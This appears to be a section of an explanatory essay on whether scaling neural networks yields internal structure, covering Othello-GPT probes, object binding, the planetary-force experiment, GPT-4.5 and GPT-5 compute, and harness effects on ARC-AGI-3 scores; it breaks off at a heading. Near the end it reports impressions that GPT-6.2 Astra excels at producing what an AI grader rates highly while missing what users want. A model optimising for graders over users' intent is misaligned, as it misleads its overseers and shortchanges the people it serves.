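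The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tokens representing the squares played. The researchers gave the network no description of the grid or the discs' colours.

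After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on a random network. A nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with 26% on a random network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had flipped, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game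 can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while one for "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 75%. Adding a single vector to the activations in each layer was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation. Earlier linear probes had failed because researchers were looking for the wrong concept, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a structure.

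The result doesn't seem to depend on one particular network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

Benjamin Spiegel, in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), doubts that Othello-GPT tells us much about models of ordinary language. A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, but a description in words leaves out most of the physical world. People can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. Spiegel's argument is a good reason not to treat Othello-GPT as proof that language models understand physics. It matters less for abilities people exercise mainly through words and symbols.

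Spiegel also argues that the network relies on a collection of shortcuts. Under one reported rule, square B4 counts as empty if nobody played there before someone played A4, which is wrong if someone plays B4 later. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. But changing the board representation still changed its predictions late in the game, so Othello-GPT seems to use both a board representation and shortcuts.

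### Variables for arbitrary words

An abstract rule applies whatever words fill its slots, so knowing what the words mean doesn't help in following it. In the sequence "ball cup ball, fish lamp fish, door moon", the next word should be "door", because the first two groups follow the pattern ABA. If they had followed ABB, the next word would be "moon". Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study how seven-month-old infants learn rules, and Marcus has argued that people need built-in machinery for handling symbols.

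Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to Meta's Llama3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. It solved 95% of them after two examples. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which compare parts of the input in parallel, and the researchers found three groups of heads that together carry out the rule:

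1. In early layers, heads at the last word of an example find the earlier word that matches it and pass on mainly the position of that word. "Ball" becomes something like "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the variables from the earlier examples to predict that the new one will also end in A.
3. In later layers, a third group retrieves the word that A stands for in the new example, which is "door".

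To test the first step, the researchers paired prompts whose examples ended in the same word but followed different rules, such as "ball cup ball" and "cup ball ball". They copied the activations at the final "ball" from the second prompt into the first. This pushed the model towards the answer that the second prompt's rule would give, which it should not have done if the activations represented only the word. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. As a control, they disabled the least important heads in the same layers, and had to disable almost all the heads to get the same effect.

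This is strong evidence that the model uses something like variables, although it comes from one model, a simple task and only 20 prompts for each kind of intervention. The variables are imperfect, because the first two groups of heads keep some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. Their result supports the old claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind, but counts against the claim that those symbols have to be built in.

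### Variety in the data

Transformers might learn variables easily because attention is good at checking whether two words match. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested this by training small networks from scratch on similar problems. They swapped the average activation for one rule with the average for the other, and measured how often the network's answer changed to match the new rule, which they called the flip rate.

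| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Words that always had the same role | About 0% if all did | 98% if none did |

The last row shows that networks can perform well without learning the rule. When every word had the same role throughout training, networks could instead learn which words were As and which were Bs. They did almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind. But when the researchers reversed the roles, networks trained on only 100 words failed, while those trained on more words still succeeded.

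Li and Webb measured these flip rates when each network first became accurate. With the smallest vocabularies, the lack of variety only delayed the symbolic mechanism, which emerged after much longer training.

The design of the network mattered much less. A plain multilayer network without attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. The plain network also reached 100% on another task, remembering which description belonged to which name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall". Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

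Their evidence shows that these small tasks don't require attention. But even the plain network gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared, and used those vectors again to produce its answer, so it didn't have to learn that two occurrences of "ball" were the same word. The small transformers reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama and applied the rule in a different way. Nobody has yet worked out how the plain network applies the rule.

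### Objects in pictures

People seem to group what they see into objects from infancy. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision transformers represent which patches of a picture belong to the same object. The best probe predicted this from the activations for two patches by multiplying features of one by features of the other, much as attention does. Always answering "different objects" would have been right 72.6% of the time. On a large version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, with almost two-thirds fewer errors.

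Recognising kinds of thing is enough to tell that a patch of dog and a patch of chair belong to different objects. The probe seems to have used more than that, because it did better than a probe that first classified each patch. In one test picture with several red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers distinguished the individual cars, but later layers increasingly treated them all as one.

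The researchers also shuffled the part of the activations that the probe had linked to objects. The overlap between the regions the model marked for individual objects and the true regions fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they supplied the correct grouping instead, the overlap rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also made the model worse at its original training task. These results suggest that the model uses the information, though the shuffling may have disturbed other things too, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that binding causes better performance.

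How a network trains matters a great deal. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture, scored only 76.3% with the same kind of probe, although its architecture was similar. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, scored 82.9%. DINOv2 learns to give matching descriptions to altered views of the same picture. As with data augmentation, people supply some of the knowledge in CLIP and DINOv2, by writing the captions and choosing the alterations. MAE's training relies less on such knowledge, and its task is the closest of the three to predicting missing text.

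These models also learn only a limited notion of an object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal for "same object" weakens as image patches get further apart, then levels off above zero. The signal is also weaker for large objects and less reliable at separating two objects of the same kind. The models have therefore learned something closer to "these nearby patches belong together" than to a full concept of an object. Tests on still pictures also can't show whether a model expects a hidden object to continue to exist, as infants do.

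### The planets without Newton

The clearest negative result comes from a network that was excellent at its task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The question was whether it had stopped at accurate orbits, as Kepler did, or had also found something like Newton's law of gravity:

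F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces, using 1% of the true values for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples, the program found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. Three of them, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), left out distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

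The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the transformer received only positions. Heavy and light planets follow almost the same path around a sun, so very little about a planet's mass, which the force depends on, can be inferred from its orbit. But a transformer that lacked only the masses should still have predicted that the force falls with distance. The five formulas are probably signs that the transformer had no general law, not five laws it had discovered.

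Vafa and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a network did lead to the law of gravity, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

The same team tested Othello by training networks on small sets of made-up answers that depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board should treat different sequences of moves as equivalent if they lead to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had first learned to play scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Learning the game improved this score for the four other designs tested, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart. They tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, as might be expected of networks trained to predict the next move.

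Architecture did matter in a simpler task, keeping track of a position on a line. The transformer did worse than networks that update a running memory with each input, a structure that suits the task. This qualifies Li and Webb's conclusion that variety in the data matters more than architecture.

### Tangled representations

Some researchers think that ordinary training tends to produce disorganised networks even when the output is perfect. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of network that draw identical pictures of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The first kind came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing which ones to develop further, without a fixed target. They trained the second kind in the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting its parameters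 to bring its output closer to the finished skull.

Because these networks are so small, the researchers could display each unit's contribution as an image. The evolved networks were mostly well organised, with separate parts for separate features. Kumar and colleagues call the trained ones fractured and entangled. A fractured network handles one idea with several disconnected pieces. It is as if it had learned addition separately for physics and accounting, so that improving at one didn't improve the other. In an entangled network, features that should be independent affect each other. Changing a person's hair colour might also change the trees in the background. When the researchers varied individual parameters, the evolved networks produced much more meaningful variations than the trained ones did.

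This shows that identical output can come from very different internal structures, but it is weak evidence about large language models. Training a network to reproduce one picture rewards only correct pixels, not representing the two sides of a skull as mirror images. Varied data might lead to such representations, as it did in Li and Webb's experiments. The Picbreeder networks also had the advantage of growing from simple ones while people selected the results. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same problem, and expect it to do the most harm where training examples are scarce, such as at the edge of human knowledge.

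### How both sets of results can be true

The positive and negative findings mostly come from tests of different things. Probes show whether a network contains certain information, and interventions show whether it uses that information for a task it already does. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the same information when it learns something new. A network can pass the first two tests but fail the third.

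Othello is the best case for comparing them, because researchers have tried all three on it. With the right linear probe, anyone could read the board from Othello-GPT and count the discs to see who is ahead. But further training doesn't necessarily lead a network to use its representation of the board for this, and in experiments by Vafa and colleagues, the networks that scored lower on recognising boards were also worse at learning new tasks like this one. The comparison isn't exact, since the two teams trained different networks. Vafa's team gives two figures for how often their Othello models' top predictions were legal, about 90% and nearly 100%, so their models may have learned the game less well than Othello-GPT did.

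Training on prediction rewards a network for learning whatever helps it predict the next token. This explains both sets of results. Tracking the board helps predict moves, so Othello-GPT learned to do it, along with some shortcuts. The orbit network could predict positions very accurately without a law of force, so training did little to push it toward one. It could predict orbits in new solar systems, so Chen and colleagues would probably say that it had a picture of the world. But it couldn't use that picture to answer a different question about the same planets, which someone who understood gravity could do.

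General intelligence depends more on the ability to reuse knowledge than on whether a network contains variables or objects. The orbit experiment doesn't show that large language models lack this ability, because its network was small and had learned only one task. Language models train on text about a huge number of tasks, and a mechanism that helps with many of them improves their predictions more than one that helps with a single task.

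### Whether scale improves acquired structure

Few of these studies measured the effect of size. Li, Salehi and colleagues measured it for object binding, using four sizes of DINOv2. Their probe's accuracy was 86.7%, 87.5%, 90.2% and 88.8% from the smallest model to the largest, a slight improvement overall. Even the smallest did much better than the large MAE model, so the training method mattered more than size for object binding.

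The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language. Newer generations of models have a larger share of units that respond to several languages. Disabling those units does disproportionate damage, which suggests that they handle meaning independently of any one language. But the effect tracks how developed a model is, not just its number of parameters.

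Li and Webb didn't vary the size of their networks in this way, but their results support scaling up the training data. Larger training sets usually contain more words, situations and patterns, which makes shortcuts less useful and general rules more useful. A thousand more examples of the same kind might add very little. If variety matters more than quantity, developers would do better to look for new kinds of data than to collect more of the same.

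Researchers could test this directly by extending the orbit experiment. They could train networks of several sizes on planets alone, then on planets, falling objects, pendulums and tides together, and have each network predict the force in a situation absent from its training data. If the force formulas came closer to Newton's law as the networks and the range of tasks grew, scale would be producing structure that transfers. If the orbit predictions improved but the formulas remained nonsense, better prediction would not be enough to produce that structure.

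## Which changes produced the gains of 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the best systems went from solving almost none of ARC's harder puzzles to solving nearly all of them. These gains would be good evidence for the strong scaling claim if developers had only trained larger networks on more text, but they also changed several other things, often in the same model.

### Four sources of improvement

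Larger pretraining is scaling in its original sense, with a bigger network and more text but the same task of predicting the next token.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as programs or proofs. Software checks each result, and the model adjusts and tries again, as the news site Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The site credits this practice with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

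Without any change to its parameters, a model can also use more computation per answer by writing out more intermediate steps or making several attempts. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

The harness also leaves the parameters unchanged. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares a model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass notes under the door. The harness is the program outside the room that carries out each request and controls what information goes back in.

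| Source | What changes | What designers supply |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | The network's size and parameters | More text and computers |
| Reinforcement learning | The parameters | Tasks and a way to check answers |
| More computation per answer | The length or number of attempts | A larger budget |
| Harness | What the model sees and can do | Rules for memory, tools and permissions |

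None of these changes puts a list of objects or a causal graph into the network, but all except larger pretraining involve new human decisions about how a task should go. For example, someone has to write the checker for a programming problem, although the checker specifies only what counts as success, not how to achieve it.

The four changes interact, so their effects don't add up. For example, reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning.

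### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of larger pretraining. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train across several computer clusters because no single one was big enough. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. The higher prices probably reflect the model's size.

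The result disappointed people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. But GPT-4.5 may still have improved as much as scaling trends predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, so they probably used similar methods. GPT-4.5 did about as well as, or better than, that trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining computation. Extrapolating from one company's models to another's is risky, but the two findings are compatible, because the improvement expected from ten times the computation can be too small to justify using it.

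OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much computation on pretraining as on everything after it. The new reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. In its illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training matches an earlier one given $200 million and $2 million.

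This comparison leaves out several uses of computation. A model that reasons at length needs more computation for every answer, which offsets some of the saving in training. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's 2024 computation went on experiments. Finding the methods that reduced GPT-5's training computation therefore took a lot of computation. If a larger model also wrote some of a smaller one's training data, part of the larger model's computation should arguably be counted toward the smaller one's total.

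GPT-5 is evidence against the idea that larger pretraining drove the progress of 2025. It is much weaker evidence against scaling in general, because developers were scaling reinforcement learning instead. Epoch AI found that tripling the computation for reinforcement learning was at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, and cites an estimate that reinforcement learning computation could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of the pretraining budget to equal pretraining in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to end within about a year and GPT-6 to need more training computation than GPT-4.5.

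### Studies that separate scale from method

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the progress came from scale. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

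Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, C is its training computation and a is a constant. "Period" captures methods that spread through the whole field, "developer" captures a company's own methods, and "remainder" captures whatever is particular to one model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, and multiplying C by ten adds 0.79 to it.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier models' performance to computation. In their data, the best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while computation grew about 5,000-fold. Better shared methods raised scores only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computation would have. Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50.

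The frontier result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training computation, which Mertens and colleagues put at 10^27.6 operations. Transformer reports that each main GPT release was about a hundred times larger than the last and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to keep up. That puts GPT-4 near 10^25, so if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much, its figure would be near 10^26. The second column below recalculates the breakdown using 10^26 and the same fitted equation.

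| Contribution to the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 (log-odds) | Published | With 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | −0.1 |

With the lower figure, computation accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, and the large negative remainder almost disappears. Mertens and colleagues had read that remainder as a sign that GPT-4.5 used its computation inefficiently. Llama 2 is also a questionable starting point, because GPT-4 came out in the same period and was much better. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, computation grew about tenfold, not 5,000-fold. The ranking of the factors is more trustworthy than the percentages, because Mertens and colleagues still found that scale was the largest factor when they repeated their analysis without the uncertain estimates.

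More importantly, the study leaves out reasoning models, because nobody had the data to count the computation they use while answering. It therefore covers progress up to GPT-4.5 and little after it. When the researchers added ten early reasoning models, scale was still the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

Scale and method are also hard to separate because some methods work much better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes produced 88% of the improvement in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They were the switch to transformers from LSTMs, networks that update a running memory with each word, and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data. Both improve efficiency more as computation grows, so a developer who stayed small would have gained little from either. The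 estimate relies on extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, much of the apparently steady progress in methods came from growing computation, which made these two changes more valuable.

### The computation behind the 2026 models

Outsiders know much less about the models of 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't break down how much each contributed. Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would take more computation than GPT-4.5 was reasonable, but it dates from 2025. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes Astra as far too large to run on board a robot, which establishes little except that the model isn't small.

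It is no easier to tell which changes produced the gains in newer models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November 2026. The benchmark charts there show it reaching a given score at a much lower cost than Anthropic's models. The low price could come from a smaller network, better training, shorter answers or a business decision. Outsiders can't change a model's training, but they can vary its harness and how much it reasons, and compare the scores.

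### One model with two harnesses

Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games came from different harnesses. The standard one keeps only the model's own notes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue from there.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (score, approximate cost) | Provider Adapter (score, approximate cost) |
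|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The reasoning setting is a poor measure of total computation, though, because runs with reasoning switched off cost the most with either harness. The model presumably needed more moves when it reasoned less about each one.

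OpenAI had reported that in July tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. With its reasoning retained and its history compacted, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

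ARC Prize had explained such failures differently after studying 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a single action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked, and they sometimes abandoned a correct idea. The two explanations partly overlap, since a model without access to its earlier reasoning will easily lose a good idea. But forgetting wasn't the whole problem, because even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

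Separating the effect of the harness from that of the model requires scores for both models with both harnesses. OpenAI estimates the missing score, Sol's with a harness like Astra's, at about 30%, according to a footnote quoted by the Hacker News commenter intenex.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with retained context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

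Many reports, including The Next Web's by its own admission, compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which combines the effects of the new model and the new harness. In the table, replacing Sol with Astra adds about 55 points with the standard harness and 70 with the other harness. Changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The Next Web's headline is too strong, because the new model contributed more than the harness. OpenAI hasn't said what made the new model better, so the 55 points could come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

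The effect of a harness varies widely and can be negative. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Strands harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. By contrast, ARC Prize (2026) describes a winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 contest that got its best score with all its extra machinery turned off.

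The adapter that raised Astra's score by 37 points is a kind of designed structure, but a minimal one. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter manages memory and adds no knowledge of the games, of objects or of what counts as winning. It assumes only that earlier reasoning is worth keeping and that a summary can replace the rest. OpenAI also trains its models to work this way, so the standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is fair, because Astra could write whatever notes it liked and evidently didn't write good enough ones. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and a harness partly makes up for this weakness from outside the network.

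### Tools and search as symbolic structure

Gary Marcus interprets these developments differently. He has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks aren't enough and need to be combined with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. A network's output is plausible but not always true, so he thinks developers who need reliable results have to surround the network with ordinary code. He told an interviewer in November 2026 that companies have done this since late 2023 but won't admit it, partly from pride and partly because, as Infobae quotes him, it is easier to raise money with a simple story. As an example of such a story, Infobae cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that cleverness and new methods matter little compared with computation, data and the length of training.

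Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose harness leaked in March 2026. Infobae reports that the harness had more than 500,000 lines, and that a study estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes a 3,167-line component at the harness's centre with 486 branch points, which he thinks the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. He writes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". He also counts code execution as symbolic AI, because when a model runs a program, the program does an important part of the work.

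Other researchers make related arguments. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point to large models' persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. *Position* tries to prove that a system that sends each task to a specialised agent learns from far less data than one general model. But its calculation assumes that the system picks the right agent with negligible error, and that the single model can't make use of how tasks divide up, though large networks may well learn to do so.

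The best experimental support for built-in structure comes from a small project, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program has no neural network and searches for rules, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with the 2025 winning score of 24%. This is built-in structure in the full sense, and it clearly helped at a very low budget. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 92% on ARC-AGI-2 without anyone writing such pattern-matchers for it, so the experiment is better evidence that structure saves money than that general intelligence requires it.

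Marcus is right that companies stopped relying on larger pretraining alone, and GPT-4.5 shows why. His claim that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic parts is much less secure, since he doesn't compare it with the same harness around a weaker model. The number of lines of ordinary code doesn't measure how much that code contributes. According to Infobae, Marcus also says that symbolic AI really is computer programming. If so, almost all software is symbolic AI, including the code that trains a neural network, and it is true but uninteresting that AI companies use it.

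### Search and learning as general methods

The opposing reading is that the same developments support the Bitter Lesson, because Sutton recommended search as well as learning. The developments include both, since reinforcement learning is a form of learning and trying many solutions to keep the one that passes a test is a form of search. The network is still general-purpose, and its output determines when a program runs, much as a person chooses when to use a calculator.

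An Infobae column's account of older systems supports this reading. The expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge in hand-written rules. Now the model supplies the knowledge, and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 builders wrote rules for each case and used the model only to draft text or extract a fact, because it failed to stay on task when run for ten steps without supervision.

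The model may also make its own symbols. During the games, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In a separate test, the designers gave Astra a general harness for running code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it built its own model of the maze, writing a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

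Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating", though he says the key question is how robust the ability is. The shorthand vindicates the view that symbols are useful for this kind of reasoning. But designers didn't build symbols into Astra, just as they didn't build variables for arbitrary words into Llama. If general-purpose networks can learn to construct symbolic models when a task requires them, designers have less reason to build such models in.

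Astra's results with robots also support the idea that the network is general. According to Understanding Robots, it briefly had the top rating on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for that purpose, and Astra itself specified the exact positions of the gripper. But it pauses for seconds before each movement, which is much too slow for most real tasks.

The general-methods reading also has a weakness, because Astra didn't have to build all the structure it used. Bennett describes search as building a solution within a structure that someone has already provided, such as a map or the rules of a game. People provided the rules in Go, whereas Astra mostly had to construct the map itself. But a programming language gives Astra logic and arithmetic that it doesn't have to learn. The human testers had no such tool, so ARC Prize attributes the results with code to the model and its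 tools together.

Part of the disagreement is only about labels. Bennett and d'Avila Garcez both criticize pure scaling, but they classify much the same technique differently. Bennett calls o3 a hybrid because it reasons in steps. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, groups prompting a model to reason in steps with ever-increasing computation, and says neurosymbolic AI should replace both.

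### Observations that would separate the readings

The results for Sol and Astra suggest that the added structure did not produce most of the gain. If it had, removing the harness should have removed most of the gain, and putting the older model into the new harness should have recovered most of it. Instead, most of the improvement remained with the standard harness, and Sol's estimated score with retained context is still about 70 points below Astra's. This is one pair of models on one set of games, and one of the four scores is an estimate. The same test on programming tasks, with Claude Code wrapped around models from 2023 to 2026, would address Marcus's claim directly.

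Researchers could measure how much field-specific knowledge a harness contains by moving it between fields such as games, law and chemistry and counting how much they have to rewrite. A harness that needs no changes is a general method. They could also add hand-written knowledge of objects and causes to the best available model and see whether it does better at equal cost on a new kind of puzzle. If the advantage lasted through several generations of models, as it did with increasing computation in the force-field experiments, the case for built-in structure would be much stronger.

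Tasks that no program can check would test how widely the newer methods work. Marcus suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra does best where answers are verifiable. The early reports that thezvi collected fit this. They describe a model that solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has trouble working out what the user wanted. These reports are impressions rather than measurements, but they are what one would expect if much of the recent gain came from training against an automated checker.

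## What researchers expect from further scaling

Outsiders can't retrain a model like GPT-6 Astra with one component removed, so people often ask researchers how far they think scaling will go. Critics of scaling often cite a survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

### The AAAI survey

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% agreed that "scaling up current AI approaches" is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey was run for a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field and had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research.

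TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presents this as the view of all 475 respondents, but they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is a percentage of roughly 150 to 260 people. Even with 150, the margin of error would be only about seven points, which would still leave a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people who chose the topic may have had stronger views on it than those who skipped it.

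The wording is also ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" could mean larger pretraining alone, which is roughly how TechSpot paraphrases it. It could also include reinforcement learning and tools, since reasoning models were just appearing while the panel worked on its report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, or even everything the field was doing, including symbolic methods. Astra's results need not change the mind of a respondent who doubted only larger pretraining, but they are harder to reconcile with doubt about all current methods. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

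Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough don't necessarily want more built-in structure, since the missing piece could be a better way of learning. In another survey question, closer to the issue of structure, AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. That suggests a lot of support for structure among people interested in reasoning. But it isn't clear what the percentage measures. If it measures lines of code, Claude Code is already at least half symbolic, which is close to how Marcus sees it.

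O'Donovan and colleagues prefer this kind of survey to forecasting surveys, which they argue treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided the field is. But asking whether scaling will produce AGI is also asking for a forecast. The AAAI question is more useful here because it is about the method.

### Why a date says little about scaling

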